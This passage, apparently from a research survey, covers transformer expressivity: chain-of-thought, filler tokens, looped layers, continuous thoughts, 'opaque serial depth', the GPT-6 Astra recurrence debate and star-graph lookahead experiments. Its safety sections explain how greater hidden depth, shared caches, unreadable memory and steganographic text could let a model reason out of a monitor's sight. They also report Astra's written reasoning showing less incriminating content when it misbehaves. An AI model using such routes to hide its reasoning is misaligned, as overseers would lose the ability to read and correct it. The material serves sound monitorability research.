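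accuracy ≤ 1/2 + exp(−¾δ²d) with at most (1 − δ) · 1.5ld steps,

accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−½δ²d) with (1 + δ) · 2ld steps.

With 200 intersections and δ = 0.2, a chain 20% longer than the shortest path is right at most 50.25% of the time, while a chain twice as long as that is right at least 98% of the time. For a majority vote among the shorter chains to be right two-thirds of the time, it would need about 7,500 chains, or over a billion with 400 intersections.

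This exponential gap is proved only for the simplified model. A real transformer might use path doubling to look several edges ahead in each pass, and would then need fewer tokens than in the simplified model. Even so, Mirtaheri and colleagues found the same pattern in a small transformer trained on bridge graphs and in a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Over some range of chain lengths, both needed many more chains to make up for each chain being slightly shorter.

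*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves limits on the accuracy any transformer can reach without the content of its chain, however it is trained. To raise accuracy above these limits, a chain must contain tokens that build on one another over a number of steps that grows with the input. The model produces the final answer in only one pass, so the chain must contain all of this serial work, although it need not be readable or faithful. In the paper's experiments, small transformers solved problems like the shuffling task perfectly with a chain but fell to chance when the researchers erased it. Open-weight reasoning models given the same problem in words also fell back to the baseline.

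### Filler tokens

A filler token, such as a dot, is the same whatever the network has computed, so it can't carry a result from a later layer back to layer 1. The network can process all the fillers in the same pass as the prompt. They add places to store and combine intermediate values, but not layers.

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, simulate circuits by assigning one filler token to every gate and one to every wire. For each level of the circuit, one transformer layer copies values to the wires and a second combines them at the gates. With polynomially many fillers, transformers can solve exactly the problems in AC0 if their numbers have constant precision, and exactly those in TC0 if their numbers have O(log *n*) bits.

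London and Kanade also proved that, at constant precision, transformers need the fillers to compute every function in AC0. Without fillers, they can be simulated by a circuit with at most *n*ᵏ gates, for some fixed *k*, and some functions in AC0 need more gates than that. The proof holds even if the weights differ for every input length. At logarithmic precision, they could not prove that fillers help, because the known lower bounds for TC0 circuits are too weak. They also showed that fillers can't replace depth at constant precision. For any fixed number of layers, transformers with some larger fixed number of layers can solve problems that the shallower ones cannot solve with any polynomial number of fillers.

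Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, use logic to show that transformers with filler tokens reach TC0. They start from a formula with *k* variables, each standing for an input position, and assign one filler to every combination of values, *n*ᵏ in all. Each filler computes whether the formula is true for its combination. To evaluate "for some *x*" or "for every *x*", it averages over the fillers that differ from it only in *x*, then checks whether the average is above zero for "some" or equal to one for "every". Each step of the formula takes one layer.

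Minimax to three moves is a formula of this kind. If one filler token holds the final evaluation of each line of play, three more layers can work out whether White has a winning move. With 30 legal moves per position, searching one move further takes one more layer and 30 times as many fillers. Fillers therefore allow a wider search, but a deeper one also needs more layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that fillers let a decoder simulate an encoder of the same depth, using one block of *n* fillers for each layer. Each block attends to the block before it, which already contains information about the whole input. The log-depth method for reachability, which relies on attention in both directions, therefore works in decoders too. A 32-layer network with a prompt of 1,000 tokens would need 32,000 fillers.

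Training a network to use filler tokens is much harder than proving that it can use them. London and Kanade trained two-layer decoders to compute the parity of 20 to 300 bits. Without fillers, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits, and with one filler per bit it stayed high on much longer inputs. But fillers helped only when they also trained the network to output, at each filler, whether the input contained at least a certain number of 1s. When they trained only on the final answer, no network did better than chance at any length.

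The kind of attention also matters. Amiri and colleagues proved that a hard-attention transformer needs more than polynomially many dots to compute parity, whereas a linear number of written steps is enough. In their experiments with ordinary transformers, dots helped much less than written steps, even when the dots far outnumbered the input bits.

### Repeated layers

A looped transformer runs its first layers once, repeats a middle block several times and finishes with a few more layers. Ten loops of a four-layer block give 40 layers in series, as many as an ordinary 40-layer network, with a tenth of the weights. The network can also run more loops on longer inputs, so its depth is no longer fixed. *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) explains that the intermediate results stay in the vectors at each position and never become tokens.

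Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with O(logᵈ *n*) loops and polynomially many fillers solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ, the class of polynomial-size threshold circuits with depth O(logᵈ *n*). They first showed that log *n* loops and the fillers are enough to solve every problem in NL. The network uses the fillers to translate the problem into reachability, then uses the loops to solve reachability by path doubling. For the general result, they used the same approach with another complete problem, evaluating a circuit that the input describes.

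This second problem covers games. If play on a graph always ends within *d* moves, the equivalent circuit has *d* levels, and the network can evaluate it with a number of loops proportional to *d*. For an input of a million tokens, log₂ *n* is about 20 and its square is about 400, so the network could in principle look ahead hundreds of moves without writing any text. If the number of loops may grow as any power of log *n*, the network can solve every problem in TC, which is also called NC. Two-player reachability with no limit on the length of play is P-complete, so the network cannot solve it unless NC equals P.

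A looped network can solve more problems if it runs more loops. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a 2025 proof that looped transformers can simulate a chain of thought by using extra positions as scratch space. With polynomially many loops, they can therefore solve every problem that a chain of polynomial length can. Running that many loops loses the speed advantage, since each loop must finish before the next can start.

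On problems that suit parallel computation, loops need fewer serial rounds than written tokens do. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) proves such an advantage for latent thought, its term for methods that feed vectors back into the network instead of text. Loops have this advantage on graph reachability, for example, because each one can double the distance covered from every node at once, while each written token carries only a few bits to the next pass.

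### Continuous thoughts

Latent thought can also form a chain. In a method called Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), the model uses its final vector directly as the next input instead of choosing a token. Each of these vectors, called a continuous thought, adds a full pass of serial depth, as a written token does, but can carry thousands of bits.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that one such vector can hold the whole frontier of a breadth-first search. Their transformer has two layers, and its prompt lists the edges of a directed graph, a starting node and two candidate nodes, exactly one of which the start can reach. After *c* thoughts, the vector is

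t_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ u_v, summed over all nodes v in V_c,

where V_c is the set of nodes within *c* edges of the start and u_v is the vector for node *v*. The node vectors are at right angles to one another, so the network can still tell from the sum which nodes it contains. If edges lead from A to B, from A to C and from B to D, the first thought is (A + B + C)/√3 and the second is (A + B + C + D)/2.

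To get from one thought to the next, the first layer copies the two ends of each edge into a single token. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every edge that starts at one of its nodes and adds the node at the other end. The feed-forward step then removes small traces of other nodes and gives the remaining nodes equal weight. After as many thoughts as the longest distance in the graph, the network compares the two candidates with the final vector and picks the candidate that the vector contains.

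A written token can name only one node, so a chain of text must follow the branches one at a time or list them all. Zhu and colleagues contrast their result with Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, which uses a quadratic number of written steps. On graphs with few edges, the breadth-first chain of Amiri and colleagues needs far fewer steps than that. No proof shows that written chains need more steps than continuous thoughts, and Zhu and colleagues leave that question open.

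Continuous thoughts are slower than path doubling but need much less space. They extend the search by one edge per pass, so covering a distance of 128 edges takes 128 passes, or 256 layers in series, while doubling takes seven rounds. They need less space because they search from a single starting node and can record the result in one vector with a few numbers per possible node, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's doubling method needs a filler token for every triple of nodes.

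Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 768 numbers per token on questions that take three or four steps. It was almost always right with continuous thoughts but scored about 75% with written steps. A 12-layer network with written steps scored 83%, where guessing would score 50%. These written steps gave only the path to the answer. The networks that Amiri and colleagues trained to write out a full breadth-first search solved their graphs perfectly, so the low scores may be due more to what the written steps contained than to the limits of text.

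The trained network's thoughts resembled those in the construction, but with more weight on promising branches. At the first step, edges that start at a reachable node received an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for other edges. By the fourth step, these averages were 0.29 and 0.12, but edges on the path to the answer scored 2.23. The network learned to keep other branches in its thoughts even though its training data showed only the path to the answer.

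### The resources compared

The classes below assume numbers of O(log *n*) bits and a fixed set of weights, except in the case of polynomial width. For that case, Li and colleagues proved that transformers can solve every problem in TC0 if each input length may have its own weights.

| Resource | Class reached | What it buys for search |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of layers | Within TC0 | Lookahead to a fixed number of moves, or distances that double with every layer or two |
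| Polynomial width, fixed layers | TC0 | More lines or nodes at each stage |
| Polynomially many filler tokens | Exactly TC0 | Room for every line up to a fixed number of moves |
| About log *n* written steps | Within TC0 | No known gain |
| About *n* written steps | All regular languages and some others | Following one chain of pointers to its end |
| Polynomially many written steps | Exactly P | Reachability, two-player games on a listed graph, and planning under uncertainty |
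| About log *n* loops, with fillers | Exactly TC1, which contains NL | Reachability at any distance |
| Loops growing as any power of log *n*, with fillers | NC | Two-player games that end within about as many moves as there are loops |
| Polynomially many loops, with scratch positions | P | The same as polynomially many written steps |
| *D* continuous thoughts | No exact class proved | Breadth-first search to a distance of *D* edges |

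## Counting the serial steps available inside real networks

Membership in TC0 does not distinguish a language model with 26 layers from one with 62. Layer counts are also hard to compare across models, because designs differ in what they call a layer and some layers contain more steps in series than others. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts elementary operations instead. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that a system can run without passing through readable text.

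### From a small network to Gemma 3

The definition treats a network as a circuit whose gates work on numbers. A gate may combine two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, or it may apply a simple function to one number. The depth of a network that computes a function *f* is

Depth(*f*) = the smallest value, over all circuits that compute *f*, of the circuit's longest path,

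where the size of the circuit may be at most polynomial in the number of the network's parameters, which rules out giant lookup tables.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque depth by marking some values as interpretable, normally the tokens, and measuring only the paths between them. Each token a language model writes ends one path and starts another, so a thousand-token answer has the same opaque depth as its deepest single forward pass.

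Finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. One small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part | Operations in series | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply the input by a weight, apply ReLU | 1 + 1 = 2 |
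| Second hidden layer | Multiply by weights, add four products in pairs, apply ReLU | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Output | Multiply by weights, add four products in pairs | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The total is 9. Width has little effect on it, because adding *n* numbers in pairs takes only log₂ *n* rounds. With 4,000 neurons in each hidden layer, each sum would take 12 rounds instead of two, and the total would be 29.

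Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 3, a family of open-weight language models from Google. In the smallest model, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to a window of 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169 operations. Attention accounts for 71 of them, the feed-forward step for 28, rescaling before and after these steps for 68, and adding results to the residual stream for 2. The other four layers attend to the whole text, so their depth grows slightly with its length *T*.

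| Model | Layers | Upper bound for *T* tokens | At maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Lengthening the text from 1,000 tokens to 128,000 has an even smaller effect, adding 140 operations to the largest model, or just over 1%.

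Most of the operations counted in these figures are single multiplications and additions inside larger sums, so the figures don't measure how many moves a network considers. Following one pointer, for example, takes a complete attention step, so by the simple method Gemma 3 1B can follow at most 26 pointers in a row, not 4,490. The figures are also upper bounds, since a cleverer circuit might do the same work in fewer steps, and the trained weights may never use the longest path for anything resembling search.

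The hand calculations take hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote software that reads a model's code and calculates a bound in seconds. The software misses some shortcuts, and its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the software on a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many feed-forward networks, but each token passes through only a few of them, so the extra networks add width but no serial steps. The software calculated a depth of 4,096 for a model with 91 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for any one token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The researchers conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have less depth than ordinary ones. But the mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, while Gemma has 48 layers and a text of 128,000. The difference in layers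 explains about half of the gap, since the depth per layer is 146 for the mixture-of-experts model and 235 for Gemma.

### Designs with longer hidden paths

For other architectures, Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how a model's opaque depth grows with the number of layers *L*, the number of tokens *T* and the size *D* of each token's vector.

| Architecture | Opaque serial depth | Longest hidden path |
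|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | O(*L*(log *T* + log *D*)) | Up through the layers once |
| Recurrent network | O((*L* + *T*) log *D*) | Up through the layers and along the text |
| Continuous chain of thought with *C* thoughts | O(*LC*(log *T* + log *D*)) | Up through all the layers *C* times |
| Memory that stores unreadable vectors between sessions | No bound in *L*, *T* and *D* | Through any number of earlier sessions |

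A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next. With 62 layers and 128,000 tokens, a path through the network can take 62 steps up the layers and 128,000 steps along the text. With a continuous chain of thought, a model as deep as Gemma 3 27B could perform a chain of about 11.7 million operations over a thousand thoughts.

The last two formulas depend on treating the vectors as unreadable. For text diffusion models, which draft a whole text at once and revise it over several passes, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count every draft as readable, so the opaque depth is that of one pass. They acknowledge that this can be misleading. If the answer is 8 in one draft and 7 in the next, a reader can see that it changed but not why.

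### Redwood's version

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a variant of the measure in September 2026. In November, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) published the paper version, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They wanted a readability test that a developer could apply before training a model. Tokens pass if the model first learned to produce them by imitating text or other material that people can understand, and if the developer has neither added new kinds of output nor retrained the model to treat the tokens as a different type of data.

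A weighted mixture of several tokens fails this test, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues count such mixtures as readable. A chain of thought passes even if ordinary reinforcement learning has garbled it, because the test concerns the model's design, not what it eventually writes.

Redwood also uses different gates, each of which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, with the network's weights built in. One gate can therefore multiply two numbers by their weights, add the products and apply ReLU. The small network above maps one number to another, so its depth with these gates is 1 instead of 9. A circuit may have up to 10²⁶ gates.

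For Gemma 3 1B, Redwood's bound is 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 4,490. The bound is lower because Redwood combines several operations in one gate, packs two 16-bit numbers into each 32-bit value, and runs most of the rescaling in parallel with other work. Figures from the two methods therefore cannot be compared directly.

Redwood gives a rule of thumb for a standard transformer in which every layer attends to the whole text:

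depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *D*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *T*⌉ + 17).

For the dimensions of Gemma 3 1B, this comes to 76 per layer and 1,976 in total, close to the detailed count.

By Redwood's method, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and Redwood would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Some of the highest figures are misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs two long normalisation routines in each of its 61 layers, which together add about 12,200 operations to its depth. Each routine works on only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't do any reasoning, and Redwood regards the added depth as a flaw in the measure. Kimi-K3 also has an unusually high depth for its number of layers, because it uses a form of attention that carries a hidden state along the text. Redwood considers that increase a real but modest concern.

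Among open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. Redwood expects depth to grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years, if that trend continues and training compute keeps growing fivefold each year. A looped transformer can double its depth immediately by running its layers twice.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

This possibility became a public controversy in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-6 Astra would make less of the model's thinking visible. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, an anonymous source had identified the technique as recurrent depth, another name for looping.

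OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the computation graphs of the company's frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth (quoted in full in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, 2026). Hashim noted that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Kahn reported in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (2026) that OpenAI planned to share more about the architecture later. In October, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang still described the looped design as speculation in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026).

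Pachocki's statement gives a ratio without an absolute depth, and OpenAI has not published the number of layers in GPT-4. Redwood considers it plausible that OpenAI's best models just before Astra were as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models and still fit the statement. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra runs three or four loops.

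The open model Nanbeige4.2-3B loops through its 22 layers twice, which gives it 44 layers in series without extra weights. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka called looping a small architectural change and argued that it adds hidden computation just as ordinary layers or a larger model would. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* similarly argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model.

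The greater concern in the post is how far developers might take looping next. Adding ordinary layers makes training slower and more expensive, but a developer can train a looped model with few loops and then try running it with more. Huginn, an experimental model trained with 32 loops on average, can run 64. Several experts told Kahn that they were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further.

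It is unclear whether more loops would be worthwhile. Nanbeige's developers found that going beyond two passes brought little benefit and made training much more expensive. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* also cites Ouro, which uses four loops, and Loopie, a larger model with 20 billion parameters that uses only two.

*Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports that Astra's written reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models when the model misbehaves. Redwood thinks greater depth may be a significant cause, while Pachocki attributed the trend to reasons unrelated to architecture. Wang and colleagues tested small open models and found that running more loops made the written reasoning less revealing on some tasks when the prompt asked the model to conceal something. Looped models were not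 consistently harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. This supports Raschka's view that looping has no effect beyond that of the added computation, but the models tested were far less capable than Astra.

### How a shared cache can remove the limit

Capping the number of loops per token limits opaque depth only if hidden results cannot return to an earlier loop at the next token. To avoid repeating work, language models store the keys and values that each layer computed for earlier tokens in a KV cache. In an ordinary transformer, layer 12 reads only the entries that layer 12 stored, so hidden information never moves from a later layer to an earlier one.

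A looped model that runs its block ten times normally stores ten sets of entries for every token. To save memory, a designer could keep only five. Loop 6 then overwrites the entries from loop 1, loop 7 overwrites those from loop 2, and so on.

When the model starts on the next token, its first loop reads the entries for loop 1, which now hold the results of loop 6. The model can build on these for another five loops, until loop 6 overwrites the same storage for the new token. The first loop of the token after that can continue from those results. Each token therefore adds five loops to the longest hidden path. After 1,000 tokens processed one at a time, the path could run through about 5,000 loops, though no token gets more than ten.

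The model would still have to produce tokens, but they could be as uninformative as filler tokens, because the stored vectors would carry the results forward. Unlike ordinary filler, these tokens would add serial steps.

Such a design would behave more like a recurrent network than like a transformer with a few extra layers, because its opaque depth would grow in proportion to the length of the text. The model would still have to learn during training to use the longer path. Pachocki did not specify in his statement whether the depth of Astra's computation graph refers to one token or to a whole response, and there is no public evidence that Astra shares its cache in this way.

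### A lookahead budget

An example with made-up figures can show how much lookahead a given number of layers could allow. Suppose a game-playing policy has 16 layers and every position has 30 legal moves. If the policy uses one layer to read the position and one to choose the output, 14 remain for looking ahead.

Suppose each move takes two layers in sequence, one to work out the new positions and one to pass the results back towards the current position. The policy can then look seven moves ahead. If it has 64 tokens with 1,024 numbers each, those seven moves take about 1,000 serial operations by Redwood's rule of thumb.

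If path length can be doubled every two layers, the same 14 layers allow seven doublings, giving a lookahead of 2⁷ = 128 moves. This figure applies to routes on a fixed map, but not to games with an opponent, for which no doubling method is known.

Width may run out sooner. The table assumes that the policy has room for 1,000 final positions.

| What the policy considers | Lookahead | What limits it |
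|---|---|---|
| All 30 moves in every position | 2 moves | Width: three moves would need 27,000 positions |
| Three candidate moves in every position | 6 moves | Width: seven moves would need 2,187 positions |
| Two candidate moves in every position | 7 moves | Depth: there would be room for nine |
| All 30 first moves, then one likely continuation of each | 7 moves | Depth: only 30 lines |
| Routes on a fixed map, with path doubling | 128 moves | Depth, if the map is small enough to store |

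The policy runs a new forward pass for each of its moves, so over 40 moves it runs 640 layers in total. The result of each pass reaches the next only through the board, so the policy cannot store a plan or return to a half-finished calculation. It can still carry out a manoeuvre of 20 moves if the next step looks attractive in each position. But if the first step is an irreversible sacrifice whose benefit appears only after 20 moves, the later passes happen too late to help the policy decide whether to play it.

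A language model also gets a new set of serial steps for each token, and unlike the chess policy, it can write out intermediate results to use in later steps. Experiments are needed to determine how much real models can solve without writing these out.

### From limited depth to safety

Opaque serial depth matters for safety because, if working out a harmful plan takes more serial steps than one forward pass allows, an ordinary transformer has to write some of its reasoning down, where a monitor can read it. Korbak and colleagues made this argument in 2025, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised it.

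The argument depends first on how many steps harmful behaviour requires. Redwood expects plans such as running an unauthorised copy of a model to need a lot of serial thought, because a planner has to develop and revise a strategy. But opaque depth measures only how many steps are available. Known lower bounds in circuit complexity are much too weak to show how many steps such a plan needs, and some harmful choices may need very few.

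Training can also shorten the computation by storing results in the weights, as endgame tables do for chess programs. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a shallow model trained on the outputs of a much deeper one might learn skills it could not have developed by itself. They suggest that companies disclose such training.

Text must also be the only way for later layers to pass information back to the early layers. This is true of ordinary transformers. Looping the layers lengthens the computation between tokens by a fixed factor. Continuous thoughts, shared caches and unreadable memories remove the text bottleneck altogether.

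Researchers disagree about how much hidden depth should cause concern. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes a criterion by Fabien Roger, under which a model still relies mainly on text if it performs fewer than 100,000 serial operations without using text. Roger estimated that one pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so the criterion would allow about 250 passes. Under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' counting method, Gemma 3 27B would exceed the threshold in its ninth pass. A numerical limit therefore needs a specified counting method. Geoffrey Irving objected to the criterion and mentioned a figure in the hundreds, which the post interprets as a number of layers.

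Finally, the text must mean what it appears to mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that it usually does, because language models learn to use tokens by predicting human writing. Reinforcement learning can weaken the link between the text and its ordinary meaning, because it rewards useful reasoning whether or not people can follow it. A model could also hide information in ordinary-looking text. Researchers can test for this by paraphrasing the reasoning and checking whether the model's performance falls. Even an accurate chain of thought may be incomplete, since a model can write out a long calculation but make the short decision about what to use it for within a single forward pass.

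In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) studied whether training produces mesa-optimizers, learned models that themselves search for outputs that do well by some internal objective. Search takes computation every time the model runs, so they suggested that penalising computation time could steer training away from such models. The extreme case is a network that gets one pass and no memory between steps. They thought even this network could probably still search if it had enough layers to spread the stages of the search across. Their example was the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which learned to imitate the results of tree search.

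To search in one forward pass, a network needs enough depth and width, and training has to produce a search procedure instead of simpler heuristics. The imaginary 16-layer policy is deep enough for a selective search of seven moves. Learning is a more serious obstacle, because an ordinary transformer has to learn the same search step separately at several depths, and a set of heuristics may perform almost as well. Looping the same layers might make learning easier, because the network would need to learn the step only once.

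A network whose depth limits it to searching a few moves ahead can still pursue an objective its developers did not intend. An agent that acts thousands of times can also run a new short search at every step.

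## Training experiments: what lookahead transformers learn

With path doubling, a transformer of modest depth can look dozens of edges ahead on a graph if training finds suitable weights. Most tests of what transformers learn use small artificial graphs, where researchers can control how far ahead a network must look. The results seem to conflict, since some tiny transformers learn to look 20 edges ahead while a fine-tuned GPT-4o fails at six.

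### The star graph

A star graph has a start node in the centre and several branches of equal length. The goal is the last node of one branch, and the network must predict the first node after the start on the path to it. The prompt lists the edges in random order and numbers the nodes randomly. The start's neighbours all look alike, so no local pattern shows which one leads to the goal. A network that can't connect the goal to the start can only guess, and with five branches it will be right 20% of the time.

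Working backwards from the goal makes the task easy. Only one edge leads into each node, so the network can look up the previous node repeatedly until it reaches a neighbour of the start. On a branch of *m* edges this takes *m* − 1 lookups, with no alternatives to compare. The task therefore measures lookahead along a single line more than search.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced the task in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*. They trained small transformers from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba (a recurrent architecture) to write out the whole path. They trained each model on up to 200,000 graphs of a single shape. The models fitted their training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they picked the right branch no more often than chance.

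Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed how language models are trained. At every position, the model predicts the next token with the correct earlier tokens in its input. Once the input includes the first node of the path, the model can find each later node by following one edge, without lookahead. They called this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's cues. To test for it, they put a random neighbour of the start node into the answer. The models nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

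The model can then learn to look ahead only from predicting the first node. If one lookup in the chain is wrong, that prediction is no better than a guess, so getting the other lookups right doesn't improve it. With *c* candidate operations for each of *l* steps, a learner may have to try *c*ˡ combinations. Ten candidates give 100 combinations for two steps and 10,000 for four. When Bachmann and Nagarajan reversed the answer, so that the path started at the goal, even small models learned the task.

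### Twenty edges from a mixture of graphs

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, got much better results by changing the training graphs. Their networks also had to name the next node on a path to a goal, but in directed graphs of many shapes. The lookahead of a graph is the number of edges the network must search to tell the right branch from the others.

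Ordinary random graphs are poor training material because most need a lookahead of only one or two. In graphs with 41 nodes, a lookahead above six almost never occurs. A network trained on such graphs had low accuracy even at a lookahead of five. Saparov and colleagues therefore generated "balanced" graphs, in which every lookahead from 1 to 20 was equally common. The generator started each graph with a start node and several branches of about the same length. It then added a chain leading into the start node and extra nodes with several edges each, so that the network couldn't find the answer by counting edges.

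A six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, trained on 883 million freshly generated graphs, was almost perfect on new graphs at every lookahead up to 20. However, a network trained on lookaheads up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

To find out how the network solved the task, Saparov and colleagues reconstructed its computation on 2,000 individual graphs:

1. They changed the attention weights in the last layer one at a time and kept those that affected the answer.
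2. They repeated this in the earlier layers, keeping weights that affected either the answer or the important weights in the last layer.
3. For each attention step they had kept, they altered the node numbers and positions in the input to see which of them the step depended on.
4. Starting from the first layer, they joined these steps together. They dropped any step that relied on information its tokens could not yet contain, or that did not lead to the answer.

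The reconstruction revealed an algorithm called path merging. Each node's token stores the set of nodes reachable from that node. In every layer, the token attends to a node at the edge of its set and adds that node's set to its own. If A's set extends four edges to E, and E's set extends four edges to I, one merge extends A's set to I. This is path doubling with sets in place of single pointers. The method found path merging on almost every graph in the trained networks but not in an untrained one.

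Many of the merges fell short of doubling, because tokens often combined smaller sets than the largest available. Five doublings cover 32 edges, so a six-layer network can handle a lookahead of 20 without merging efficiently, and training did not reward more efficient merging. Saparov and colleagues use this to explain the poor generalisation. The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 learned merges that reached only slightly further, although six layers could have covered 20.

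Learning to search was much harder on larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on 236 million graphs, using 14 random starting points for each graph size. As the graphs grew, the share of runs that succeeded fell almost to zero. On graphs of 31 nodes, bigger models did not consistently need less training. The team also trained networks to write out a depth-first search. Three layers were enough for this task, but it also became harder to learn on larger graphs, so a shortage of layers can't be the only problem.

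### One length at a time

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) returned to star graphs but removed the shortcut and the mixture of branch lengths. Their models output only the first node, so the answer contains no later nodes to fill in by copying, and each model trained on branches of one length. Xu and colleagues count each edge from the start to the goal as one latent planning step. They excluded two-edge branches because a single lookup from the goal gives the answer.

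They adjusted accuracy for guessing with the formula

skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*),

where *k* is the number of branches. Guessing scores 0 and perfect play scores 1. They tested each model with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, and credited it with a given depth if it beat chance on at least one of the five. The bar for beating chance was a score that guessing would reach at most once in 100,000 tests.

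| Model | Training graphs | 3 edges | 4 edges | 5 edges | 6 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer transformer, from scratch | 100,000 | 4 of 5 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 10,000 | 5 of 5 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 10,000 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned | 2,000 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 | – |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 2,000 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 |
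| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 100 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, three examples in the prompt | none | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The small transformer, with 1.6 million parameters, solved three-edge branches perfectly unless there were ten of them, and failed completely at four edges. Increasing its depth to 16 or 32 layers, adding attention heads or making it wider made no difference. During training it first learned to name any neighbour of the start. After that, its accuracy either jumped to nearly 100% or stayed at chance while it memorised the training graphs. An all-or-nothing signal would produce such a jump. The Clever Hans cheat cannot be the whole explanation for Bachmann and Nagarajan's result, because their standard five-node paths also have four edges, and Xu and colleagues' models failed at that length with no later nodes to cheat on.

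OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues turned off its reasoning and put three solved examples in the prompt. The model's average skill was 0.99 at four edges, 0.82 at five and 0.63 at six. It beat chance at seven but not at eight.

Without examples, GPT-5.4 gets a ceiling of five edges, but this result depends on the scoring rule. At six edges, its skill was positive for all five branch counts, but no single score reached the threshold. The closest was 0.17 with ten branches, against a threshold of 0.178. Across all five branch counts, it answered about 207 of 500 questions correctly, compared with about 138 expected from guessing. A test on the combined results would have put the ceiling at six or higher. The rule is lenient in other cases. Qwen3-32B also gets a ceiling of five, although it solves only two branch counts and does no better than guessing on the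 other three.

Another reason for caution about the exact figures is that GPT-4o was fine-tuned on only 100 graphs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise its ceiling. It also beat chance at four edges before any fine-tuning, so it did not have to learn a method from scratch.

### Finding a method and carrying it out

The fine-tuned models could handle longer branches than they could learn from directly. After training only on five-edge branches, Qwen3-32B beat chance on eight-edge branches, and GPT-4o did so on branches of up to eight or nine edges (the paper gives both figures). But when the same models trained on six-edge branches, they never beat chance.

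When a branch was too long for them, the models often named a node that was on the correct branch but too far from the start. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. We would expect this error from a model that traces the path back from the goal and stops too soon. In the small transformer, early layers attended to the goal and later layers to nodes closer to the start, which looks more like following one edge at a time than like path doubling. However, Xu and colleagues measured attention only from the last token, so they could have missed merges elsewhere.

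When trained to write the path back from the goal, the language models all learned the task within about 20 training updates and were nearly perfect even on 20-edge branches.

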